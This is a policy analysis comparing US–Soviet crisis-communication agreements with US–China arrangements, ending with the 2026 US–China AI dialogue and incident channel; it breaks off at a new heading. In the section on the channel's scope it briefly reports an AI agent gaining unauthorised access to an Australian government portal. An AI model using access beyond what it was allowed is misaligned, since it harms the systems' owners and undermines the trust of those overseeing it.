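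The Basic Principles have the form of an agreement but read like a political understanding. They do not define unilateral advantage, describe an event that requires a response, or set up a process for complaints. In the fourth principle, the two governments declare they intend to widen the "juridical basis" of their relations, which suggests they expected to put binding duties in other texts.

The two sides soon interpreted the principles differently. Georgi Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States, wrote in February 1973 that they put a change of direction into "contractual" form, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*. He contrasted the clause on unilateral advantage with the American belief in military superiority. To Arbatov, the text seems to have meant that Washington had accepted the Soviet Union as an equal. American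 Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* is much harsher. It says the Americans accepted a Soviet draft almost unchanged, and that the draft "papered over" the two countries' conflicting interests.

The October 1973 war showed how little the principles settled. Moscow did not warn Washington of the Arab attack, and Washington did not announce its nuclear alert. Each government could accuse the other of seeking an advantage, and the principles gave them no way to decide who was right. In *Soviet Style Detente*, Baroch (1978) complained that Americans still did not grasp the meaning of détente, the easing of tension that the principles were supposed to express.

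The naval rules held up better during the same war, partly because an officer can see whether another ship is aiming its guns. They also dealt with a much easier problem than the two governments' worldwide competition for allies, which better drafting could not have settled.

### The joint centre that never opened

A narrow subject and a signed text did not guarantee success either. In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow to share data from their missile warning systems and store advance notices of launches, but the centre never opened.

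The 2000 agreement on a joint warning centre fits the pattern of an understanding becoming an obligation better than most of the five cases do. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced the idea in a joint statement on 2 September 1998, according to the Federation of American Scientists. During the change to the year 2000, American and Russian officers staffed a temporary centre in Colorado Springs to guard against false alarms caused by computer faults. Clinton and President Putin then signed the agreement in Moscow on 4 June 2000. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) cites the 1998 statement in its opening lines and lists reducing the consequences of a false warning among the centre's purposes.

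The project was cheap by military standards. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) reported that the two countries planned to spend $7 million on a renovated schoolhouse north of Moscow and finish it by June 2001.

The United States and Russia could not agree on tax and liability for the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC). Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction, as Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, explained in about 2001. Jamison thought the centre could open for testing at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled these points within two months, according to a report from that time archived by Fox News (2015). In June 2008 their lawyers were still discussing liability in Moscow. According to a leaked cable, the U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange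 Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), liability and tax had held up an agreement that had been in force since 2000.

The negotiators had foreseen some of the difficulties of working on Russian soil. On the day of the signing, the two governments issued a separate statement on the legal privileges of Americans who would work at the centre (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2000). But they left other points unsettled, and neither government could open the joint centre without the other.

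The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers avoided this problem because each government ran its own office in its own capital. The temporary centre in Colorado also had the advantage of a fixed deadline, because the two governments had to open it before 1 January 2000.

The dispute over tax and liability may not be the whole explanation. The sums were small for two nuclear powers, so leaders who badly wanted the centre could probably have found a way to pay. Relations also worsened during those years, which would have given officials less reason to compromise. An American Academy of Arts and Sciences study called the centre "potentially pathbreaking, yet currently non-operational".

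### Habits of cooperation, or cheap by-products of détente?

Scholars disagree about whether small security agreements help cause wider cooperation or merely reflect it. Fisher writes that such agreements in Cold War Europe might have changed how the two sides saw each other, reinforced a change already under way, or made little difference. Fisher finds that no one has clearly established a causal link.

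Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, takes the most favourable view. He helped design a version of the risk reduction centres in 1986, and argues that first steps need only modest political capital and can serve as "small tests of trust" before larger ones. For example, Moscow first accepted mandatory on-site inspections in the Stockholm accord of 1986, which covered military exercises in Europe. The INF Treaty of 1987 then used much more intrusive inspections to verify that missiles were destroyed.

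The political scientist Joseph Nye argues in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987) that what governments learn about nuclear danger shapes the rules they adopt, and that those rules in turn affect what they learn. This seems plausible for the five agreements. For instance, once the centres were running, officials could add new kinds of notice without designing another channel.

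The record shows small agreements leading to other small agreements more clearly than to large ones. In 1989 the two countries extended rules like those of the naval agreement to their other armed forces. According to Russia Matters, the new agreement covers soldiers who stray across a border and interference with command networks. The dates make it harder to credit the small agreements with the large ones:

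| Small agreement | Larger agreement that followed | Gap between signatures | Talks on the larger subject began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Limited test ban treaty, August 1963 | Under 7 weeks | 1958 |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, September 1971 | First SALT agreements, May 1972 | About 8 months | 1969 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, September 1987 | INF Treaty, December 1987 | 12 weeks | 1981 |

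In each case the governments had been negotiating on the larger subject for years before they signed the smaller agreement, and they had little time to form new habits between the two signings. Better relations, or a shared fear of war, more likely produced both agreements.

The sceptics also have some direct evidence from the leaders. In the April 1972 conversation, Brezhnev told Kissinger that he was "against talking about petty things" except as a corollary of big ones. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger credits his private channel to Ambassador Dobrynin with the main agreements of 1971 and 1972. His list includes Berlin, missile defences and offensive missiles, but not the accidents or naval agreements. On this reading, the leaders settled the important questions and let their staffs sign what was left.

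Other scholars doubt that such agreements achieve much once signed. Desjardins, in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, argues that governments and analysts have oversold these measures and that negotiating them can be as difficult as any other negotiation. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) finds little sign that the European measures made either side believe the other was benign. McDonnell is less critical but also expects modest results, because rivals seldom sign anything that would change the balance between them.

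But détente explains only part of the record. A review published by Air University credits Winkler with showing that navies can cooperate partly because of political tension. The two governments signed the Hotline memorandum only eight months after the Cuban crisis, and agreed to upgrade the hotline in July 1984, while Moscow was boycotting the Los Angeles Olympics. Their admirals also kept meeting every year. Both sides evidently found some of these measures useful enough to continue when they could agree on little else.

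## How have similar arrangements fared between the United States and China?

Between 1998 and 2014 the United States and China set up two secure telephone lines and signed a maritime consultation agreement and two memoranda on military conduct. These resemble the US–Soviet arrangements in form but have worked less well, mainly because Beijing has cut off talks or declined calls when relations were bad, which is when they ought to help most.

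| Arrangement | Binding? | What it provides | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultation agreement, January 1998 | Yes | Yearly meetings on safety at sea and in the air; working groups; special meetings | None; special meetings need both sides' consent |
| Leaders' telephone line, April 1998 | Apparently, as a signed agreement to set up the line | Secure calls between the two presidents | None |
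| Defence Telephone Link, February 2008 | Apparently, as for the leaders' line | Secure calls between the two defence ministries | None |
| Memorandum on notice of major military activities, 2014 | No | Voluntary exchanges about new defence policies; observers at exercises | A new policy or exercise, if a side chooses to share it |
| Memorandum on air and sea encounters, 2014 | No | Rules of behaviour for warships and military aircraft | An encounter between them |
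| Memorandum on crisis communication, promised September 2026 | Apparently unsigned | Not published | Not published |

No existing US–China arrangement requires either government to notify the other of specific events, but the 1971 and 1988 agreements with Moscow do.

### Two telephone lines and a yearly meeting

By the mid-1990s the two militaries had good reason to talk. In October 1994 aircraft from the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea, and Chinese fighters flew out to meet them. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and President Clinton sent two carrier groups to the area. Secretary of Defense William Cohen and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed the maritime agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998.

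The agreement is binding, but it mostly requires meetings. It sets no rules for captains or pilots and does not oblige either side to report an incident. The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules from the start and used a yearly meeting to review them, whereas the United States and China had no agreed rules of their own to review at their meetings until 2014.

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin first used the leaders' line in May 1998, to discuss India's nuclear tests. It was less useful after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, killing three people. Clinton tried to telephone Jiang to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call until 14 May.

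Both lines carry speech, which is a drawback in a crisis. A call requires a senior person willing to talk, and staff normally arrange it beforehand, whereas a message on the Moscow teletype arrived whether or not the leader wanted a conversation.

### The collision off Hainan

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese J-8 fighter collided about 70 miles from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

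Beijing said the American plane had veered suddenly into the fighter while spying near China's coast, and had landed without permission. Washington said its plane had been flying straight and level in international airspace and Wang had come too close. China released the crew after the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, signed a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the unauthorised landing.

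The new arrangements did little in the first days after the collision. American diplomats in Beijing spent hours trying to reach an official with authority to discuss it, and the two presidents do not seem to have used their line. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said that month that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone. A common explanation is that Chinese officials could not speak until their leaders had settled on a position, in which case better equipment would not have helped much.

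The maritime agreement proved more useful afterwards, when the two militaries held a special meeting in Guam in September 2001 to discuss safe flying. But the agreement had no procedure for the first hours after an accident. Under the 1972 agreement, American and Soviet officers could at least complain directly to the other side's naval attaché.

### The memoranda of 2014

Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping announced two memoranda in Beijing in November 2014, both of them political understandings. The memorandum on major military activities lets each side tell the other about new defence policies and invite observers to exercises. American officials had also wanted notice of ballistic missile launches, but did not get it.

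The memorandum on encounters is closer to the 1972 agreement. It calls for ships to keep a safe distance and avoid provocative acts such as aiming weapons at each other. One clause preserves each government's position on military activity off another country's coast. In September 2015 the two sides added rules for encounters between aircraft in flight and a procedure for using the defence line in a crisis.

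Dangerous encounters continued. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. American officers reported a marked drop after Presidents Biden and Xi met in California that November.

Those figures come only from the Pentagon, which decided which intercepts to call risky. If they are roughly right, the text of the rules explains little of the drop, because it did not change. Orders from Beijing are a more likely cause. Regular military talks may also have helped, but they resumed at about the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

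### Cancelled meetings and a refused call

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. It said that Pelosi had disregarded China's strong opposition to the visit. The White House called the cancellations irresponsible and said that American policy on Taiwan had not changed. It added that some military channels were still open.

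The 1998 maritime agreement was binding, but that did not protect its meeting. Fear of seeming to breach an agreement had helped keep the US Navy's 1980 review with the Soviet Navy on schedule, but it evidently mattered less in Beijing. Chinese officers had already failed to appear at a video meeting under the maritime agreement in December 2020. The American command in the Pacific accused them of not honouring their commitments, and the Chinese navy replied that the Americans had tried to impose their own agenda.

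The next test came on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese defence ministry received the request and refused it, though people often describe the call as unanswered. The Pentagon said that open lines of communication mattered most at such moments. On 9 February, the ministry said that the United States had used force against a civilian airship and so had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

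Beijing said the balloon was a weather research craft that the wind had blown off course. If so, a short message when it drifted towards Alaska might have prevented much of the trouble. No agreement required China to send one, and it gave its explanation only after the Pentagon had publicly disclosed the balloon.

Talks resumed after the California summit, but not reliably. In November 2024 the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos, and his ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reported that this was the first breakdown in a year.

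The United States has also cut contacts to show displeasure. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld restricted them after the 2001 collision, and in 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise. Not every call has failed. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack, and General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say none was coming. Milley later told the Senate he had been trying to reduce tension. His call did roughly what Armitage's message to Moscow did in September 2001, and in both cases the other side was willing to listen.

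### Seat belts for speeders

The Chinese refusals partly reflect a disagreement about what safety rules are for. American ships and aircraft often gather intelligence within 200 nautical miles of China's coast, in its exclusive economic zone. Washington holds that international law lets any country do this outside the 12-mile territorial sea. Beijing considers it a security threat and says it should stop.

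From Beijing's point of view, rules that make surveillance safer let the United States do more of it, and signing them makes China appear to accept it. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared such rules to seat belts for speeding drivers. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away, and advised other countries to "mind your own business".

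The argument assumes that danger discourages surveillance. The 2001 collision is evidence against that, because American surveillance flights off China resumed within about five weeks, and the only person killed was a Chinese pilot. The claim about legitimacy is legally weak because the 2014 memorandum expressly leaves each side's position on coastal waters unchanged. The Soviet Union also accepted rules in 1972 that left American surveillance in place.

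China's own conduct has also changed. Chinese intelligence ships have watched American-led exercises near Hawaii, inside the American exclusive economic zone, and Chinese warships have sailed near Alaska. The more often they do this, the more China gains from rules that protect ships gathering intelligence.

Still, the two countries are much less equally exposed than the United States and the Soviet Union were by 1970, because the United States watches China at close range much more than China watches the United States. Beijing may therefore be right that safety rules would help Washington more, even if its legal argument is poor. American and Soviet negotiators also dropped proposals from their own agreements because of this kind of unequal benefit.

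### The American case against an incidents-at-sea agreement

Some Americans oppose a US–China version of the 1972 agreement for different reasons. Pedrozo, a former legal adviser to the US Navy, argued in 2012 that it would miss much of the problem, because many of the Chinese vessels that harass American ships do not belong to China's navy. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship, south of Hainan. Two were fishing trawlers and two belonged to civilian agencies, so a navy-to-navy agreement would have covered only the fifth, a navy ship.

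Including the coast guard in the text has become easier to justify since China put it under military command in 2018. It would be much harder to include the maritime militia, whose crews work on fishing boats and take orders from the state. Beijing could deny that a particular trawler was acting for the government, and a captain at sea could not easily prove otherwise. An agreement that left out the militia might even encourage China to send trawlers where it would once have sent a frigate.

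Opponents also argue that enough rules exist already. The international rules of the road bind all ships, including trawlers. Pacific navies, including China's, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters in April 2014, and the memorandum on encounters followed that November. But the rules of the road were not enough for American and Soviet captains, so the 1972 agreement added bans on intimidation and a yearly review.

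China and the United States now have non-binding versions of the bans and a binding agreement to meet. Their officers reviewed how the encounter rules were working when they met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A new agreement would therefore mainly make the existing rules binding. The cancellations of 2020 and 2022 suggest that this alone would do little. Extending the rules to the coast guard would probably do more, because the memorandum does not apply to it.

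### Missile tests in the Pacific

China has a launch notification agreement with one nuclear rival, Russia, but not with the United States. Under the agreement, signed in October 2009, China and Russia tell each other about certain launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. They extended it for ten years in 2020, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists it among the bilateral arrangements still in operation. China has not joined the voluntary Hague Code of Conduct either. After China's latest test, the EU's diplomatic service used its *EU Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* to urge China to join.

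Without an agreement, China decides whom to tell about a missile test and when. On 25 September 2024 it fired an ICBM into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean since 1980. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice and called this a step in the right direction. Australia, New Zealand and France also received notice, but Japan said it had not.

The next test was received worse. On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. MarineLink's *China Alarms Other Pacific Powers With Missile Test* (2026) reports that it was probably a JL-3, which the Pentagon thinks could reach the continental United States from Chinese coastal waters. Australia, New Zealand and Japan all received short notice.

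| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| How much notice? | "Only a few hours"; later, two hours at most for those notified | In advance and in a timely manner; no figure given |
| Who received it? | Some of the countries concerned, but not all | The United States and "other relevant parties" |
| Was it enough? | No; it lacked detail and fell short of what the other four main nuclear powers do | Yes; it was a goodwill gesture and showed openness |

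The American complaints come from a State Department official quoted in Reuters' *China gave little notice, detail to US before July 6 missile test* (2026) and the American delegate in Geneva, quoted in CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026). A Chinese defence ministry spokesman presented the notice as a sign of openness in Xinhua's *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026). Since China gave no figure of its own, the two governments seem to disagree more about what China was obliged to provide than about what happened.

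China had no legal obligation to give the United States any particular notice. Li Chijiang, its disarmament ambassador, pointed out that the Hague Code is a voluntary political commitment. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, accused Washington of a double standard, because the United States launches missiles from its own submarines every year (China Daily's *China rejects US criticism over missile test notification* (2026)). Her complaint is a better argument for an agreement than against one, because a US–China version of the 1988 agreement would give Beijing the right, which it now lacks, to notice of each of those American launches.

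*Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026), an editorial in the state-controlled newspaper Global Times, raises a different objection. It cites analysts who see the demand for longer notice as an attempt to probe China's nuclear secrets. This concern has some merit, because with a day's warning the United States could send more ships and aircraft to record the flight. China has also tested far fewer missiles over the open ocean than the United States has, so an observer may learn more from each Chinese test.

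But the notice itself does not have to reveal much, as the loose 1988 rules for submarine launches show. The Chinese navy announced that its missile had landed within the designated waters, so its planners had chosen an impact area beforehand and could have shared it a day earlier.

China may also have had a diplomatic reason for waiting. When Japan received its notice, it expressed "grave concern" and urged China to reconsider the launch. A government that expects this response has an incentive to give little notice. The 1988 agreement partly avoids this problem because notice is sent by routine fax to a duty officer, without asking for an opinion on whether the test should take place.

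### A memorandum still to be signed

The two governments agreed on the AI incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. A statement released after the visit also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). For now this is a political understanding about a future memorandum, which may not be binding either, since the two memoranda of 2014 were not.

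The memorandum was apparently still unsigned in late November. A military working group on crisis communication, led by Pentagon official Cynthia Carras and Chinese senior colonel Wang Wei, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The group discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The American account does not mention a signing.

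The Chinese account of 13 November, in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026), does not mention one either. A reporter asked the Chinese defence ministry about a possible visit by the US defence secretary, which would be a natural occasion to sign one. The spokesman said only that the two sides were coordinating on talks at different levels.

The delay may come from Washington. On 15 November the Russian magazine *Profile*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the negotiations and that the two sides hoped to reach agreement before the summit in Shenzhen. This account is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources, but it suggests that Beijing is not always the reluctant party.

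At Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms among China, Russia and the United States. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), which the three leaders issued, does not mention military communications or launch notices. By then, eight weeks had passed since Xi's visit to Washington, which is not an especially long time by the standards of the US–Soviet agreements.

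## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had reached several political understandings about AI, but neither had published an AI agreement signed by both governments. The most specific understanding came in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and establish the AI incident channel. Most of the detail since then has come from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and it is unclear how much of it Beijing accepts.

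| Date | Step | Stated by both governments | Reported by the American side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | The talks were constructive | Concern about China's misuse of AI |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | The governments will hold talks on AI | The talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
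| 20 September 2026 | Talks before Xi's visit | Nothing known | A US proposal for an incident alert system |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi visits Washington | An AI dialogue and an AI incident channel | Both leaders will call AI "super intelligence" |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent's speech in New York | – | The two sides expect to exchange methods of testing models |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Unclear | Humans should be involved in military AI decisions |

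### One meeting in Geneva, one sentence in Lima

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both called the meeting "constructive", according to *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024). But each published its own account, and the talks produced no major agreement, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* (Geopolitechs). The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry.

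That August the two sides agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The second round did not take place before President Biden left office in January 2025. This did not breach any agreement, because the two sides had only stated an intention to meet again.

The second understanding of 2024 was more substantial. At their meeting in Lima on 16 November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so there is little doubt that both accepted it. It was still a political understanding, with no signed text and no way for either side to check the other's systems.

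The Lima statement was a small step for the United States, whose policy had required human control of nuclear decisions since at least 2022. It was a bigger step for China. Only that May, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to make such a commitment. But the statement covers only the final decision and does not restrict the use of AI in the warning systems that inform it, so a leader could remain fully in control and still act on a false alarm that software had produced.

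### From Beijing to Washington

President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in mid-May 2026. Neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed, in reply to a question at a press briefing, that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

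Bessent doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to write American "best practices" and "values" into the rules and then spread them to the rest of the world. Beijing could hardly present talks on those terms as a meeting of equals. Guo instead described the countries as two leading AI powers that needed to work together on development and governance.

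By July the United States had chosen Bessent to lead its delegation, but the two sides had not settled the date, place or agenda, according to Quartz (2026). One source expected China to spend the next month deciding which ministries to send. China wanted technical rather than political discussions.

Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 September the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. On 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

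The White House announced the dialogue and the channel a few hours after Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote, on 25 September in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They may still be right, because neither government has published a document signed by both.

### Two versions of the September result

The main official sources are the *Fact Sheet* (2026), which the White House posted late on 25 September, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted about seven hours later. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI side by side, and they are so similar that negotiators probably agreed on most of the wording in advance.

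| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
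| The channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The most obvious difference is the name of the technology. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese text does not mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout, so Beijing either did not agree or does not feel bound to use the term in its own documents.

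The word "superintelligence" would matter more in a signed text. Many researchers use it only for systems that far exceed human abilities, and a channel for incidents with such systems would have little or nothing to report today. The wording has already caused some confusion. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as covering incidents with each country's "superintelligence models". The Chinese wording, "AI incidents", avoids this ambiguity.

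In September 2026 the United States and China each issued its own statement, and neither statement creates a signed obligation. Washington called its version a fact sheet, and the title of Beijing's refers to "deliverables and understandings". Unusual documents can be binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were an international agreement, but those ministers had signed a single text that recorded commitments.

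The two governments may have signed an unpublished agreement, but this seems unlikely, because the White House was advertising the visit's results and would have had good reason to mention a signing. American law generally gives the State Department 120 days to publish an international agreement after it takes effect, so one from late September might not have to be published until January 2027.

The commitment is still firmer than the Geneva summit statement of 1985, because Trump and Xi agreed to establish a channel, not merely to study the idea. That is closer to the position in May 1987, a few months before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement on risk reduction centres. But by then American and Soviet negotiators had drafted an agreement with detailed protocols, whereas the United States and China have published one sentence.

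### Bessent's account

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

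The exchange of testing methods is new compared with the September statements. It would be useful because a government that knows how the other tests its models can better judge whether a warning about one of them is credible. But Bessent was describing what he expected, not what Beijing had promised, and the Chinese list of September results does not mention testing or human judgment. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that Bessent also did not announce any commitment to slow AI development.

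After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that military decisions involving AI should include humans, and he listed this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Beijing accepts this, it extends the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons.

The new understanding also seems weaker than the one in Lima, where the two leaders affirmed human *control*. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets after a ten-second look is involved in the decision but may not meaningfully control it. Bessent's account does not specify which decisions the understanding covers, or whether a human must approve each strike or only the use of the system. The answers would make a large practical difference because both countries are developing autonomous weapons.

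It is unclear whether Beijing has confirmed Bessent's account. It is plausible, because Xi had accepted human control over nuclear use in 2024 and repeated in September that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But a general principle about AI constrains Beijing much less than a commitment about how its armed forces make decisions. Until a Chinese official repeats the commitment, it is best treated as an American report of a private conversation.

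Trump's reference to "minimum guardrails" for AI is even harder to interpret, because he did not define them. He might have meant limits on what companies can release, limits on military use or just the incident channel. In September he had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The Chinese text from that month contains nothing on guardrails, and it is unclear whether Beijing has endorsed the phrase since.

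### A channel without a definition

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel and what each side would tell the other. This was still unclear in early December. American descriptions of the channel's scope have also varied. The September proposal covered national security threats, the White House fact sheet refers simply to "incidents", and Bessent spoke in November of "serious" ones.

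The choice of words would affect which incidents the two governments report to each other. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. That was an AI incident in the ordinary sense, so under the September wording Washington might be expected to report a similar case to Beijing. Under the original American proposal it probably would not, unless the breach threatened national security. Even then, it is unclear whose security would count, since the victim in June was neither the United States nor China.

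Models that anyone can download raise a different problem. Suppose criminals in a third country use a Chinese model to attack American hospitals. The Chinese developer may know nothing about it, and Washington would probably find out first. The published wording does not make clear whether Beijing would have to report the attack, whether Washington would, or whether this is an ordinary crime for the police to handle.

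The public record also lacks several more basic things:

- **A threshold.** Neither government has said how much damage, or how much risk of damage, would justify a message.
- **A duty to report.** The two sides agreed to establish a channel, but not, as far as is known, to use it when something happens.
- **Named offices.** Bessent's leading role suggests that the US Treasury may be involved, but neither government has announced who would send or receive a message.
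- **A response time.** Nothing published requires the receiving side to reply, or to have someone on duty at night.

The channel may not exist yet. On 12 November EconoTimes reported that the two governments were still developing it. A seven-week wait is not unreasonable, since the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers took months to open even with a complete agreement in place. But the two September statements do not set an opening date or describe the channel's equipment, so outsiders cannot tell how much work remains.

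Some of the missing details may exist but not be public. Governments have good reasons not to publish the telephone number of a crisis line, and they may want to keep a threshold secret so that hackers cannot stay just below it. They have less reason to hide whether either side has a duty to report, and Washington and Moscow made their 1971 reporting duties public.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

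Both governments promised another exchange around November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue met as a separate body. The White House wording seemed to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The governments probably kept their promise on 19 November if a conversation between the two presidents counts, but there is no clear public evidence of a meeting between officials who could work out what counts as an incident.

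On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new American rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese firms had used such centres abroad to get around earlier restrictions. The Chinese delegation had complained about American technology controls at the Geneva talks in 2024, so the new rule could easily take up time meant for discussing incidents. The rule evidently did not stop the presidents from talking about AI.

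Trump's views on regulation limit what the dialogue can produce. He told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A line for reporting incidents fits both positions because it regulates no company, but a shared rule on which models a company may release would be much harder to reconcile with them.

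Each side has also suspected that warnings about AI are a trick to slow its own progress. Earlier in 2026 Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" that would help China. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, had called for stricter regulation and for cooperation with China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media described his warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Both governments later softened their language, but a report of a dangerous incident could revive the suspicion, particularly if it came with a request to stop using a model.

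Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami in mid-December, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. The September statements do not promise any AI result there, and a joint G20 commitment to regulate AI seems unlikely because Washington has asked the group not to govern the technology. But the two presidents can name the offices that will run their own channel without the other members' consent.

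## What could an AI agreement borrow from these five, and where does the comparison fail?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to establish an AI incident channel, but they have not published a definition of an incident or a duty to report one. Experts in both countries have suggested additions, and most of them draw on US–Soviet practice, more for its channels and regular meetings than for its duties to notify.

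### Current proposals

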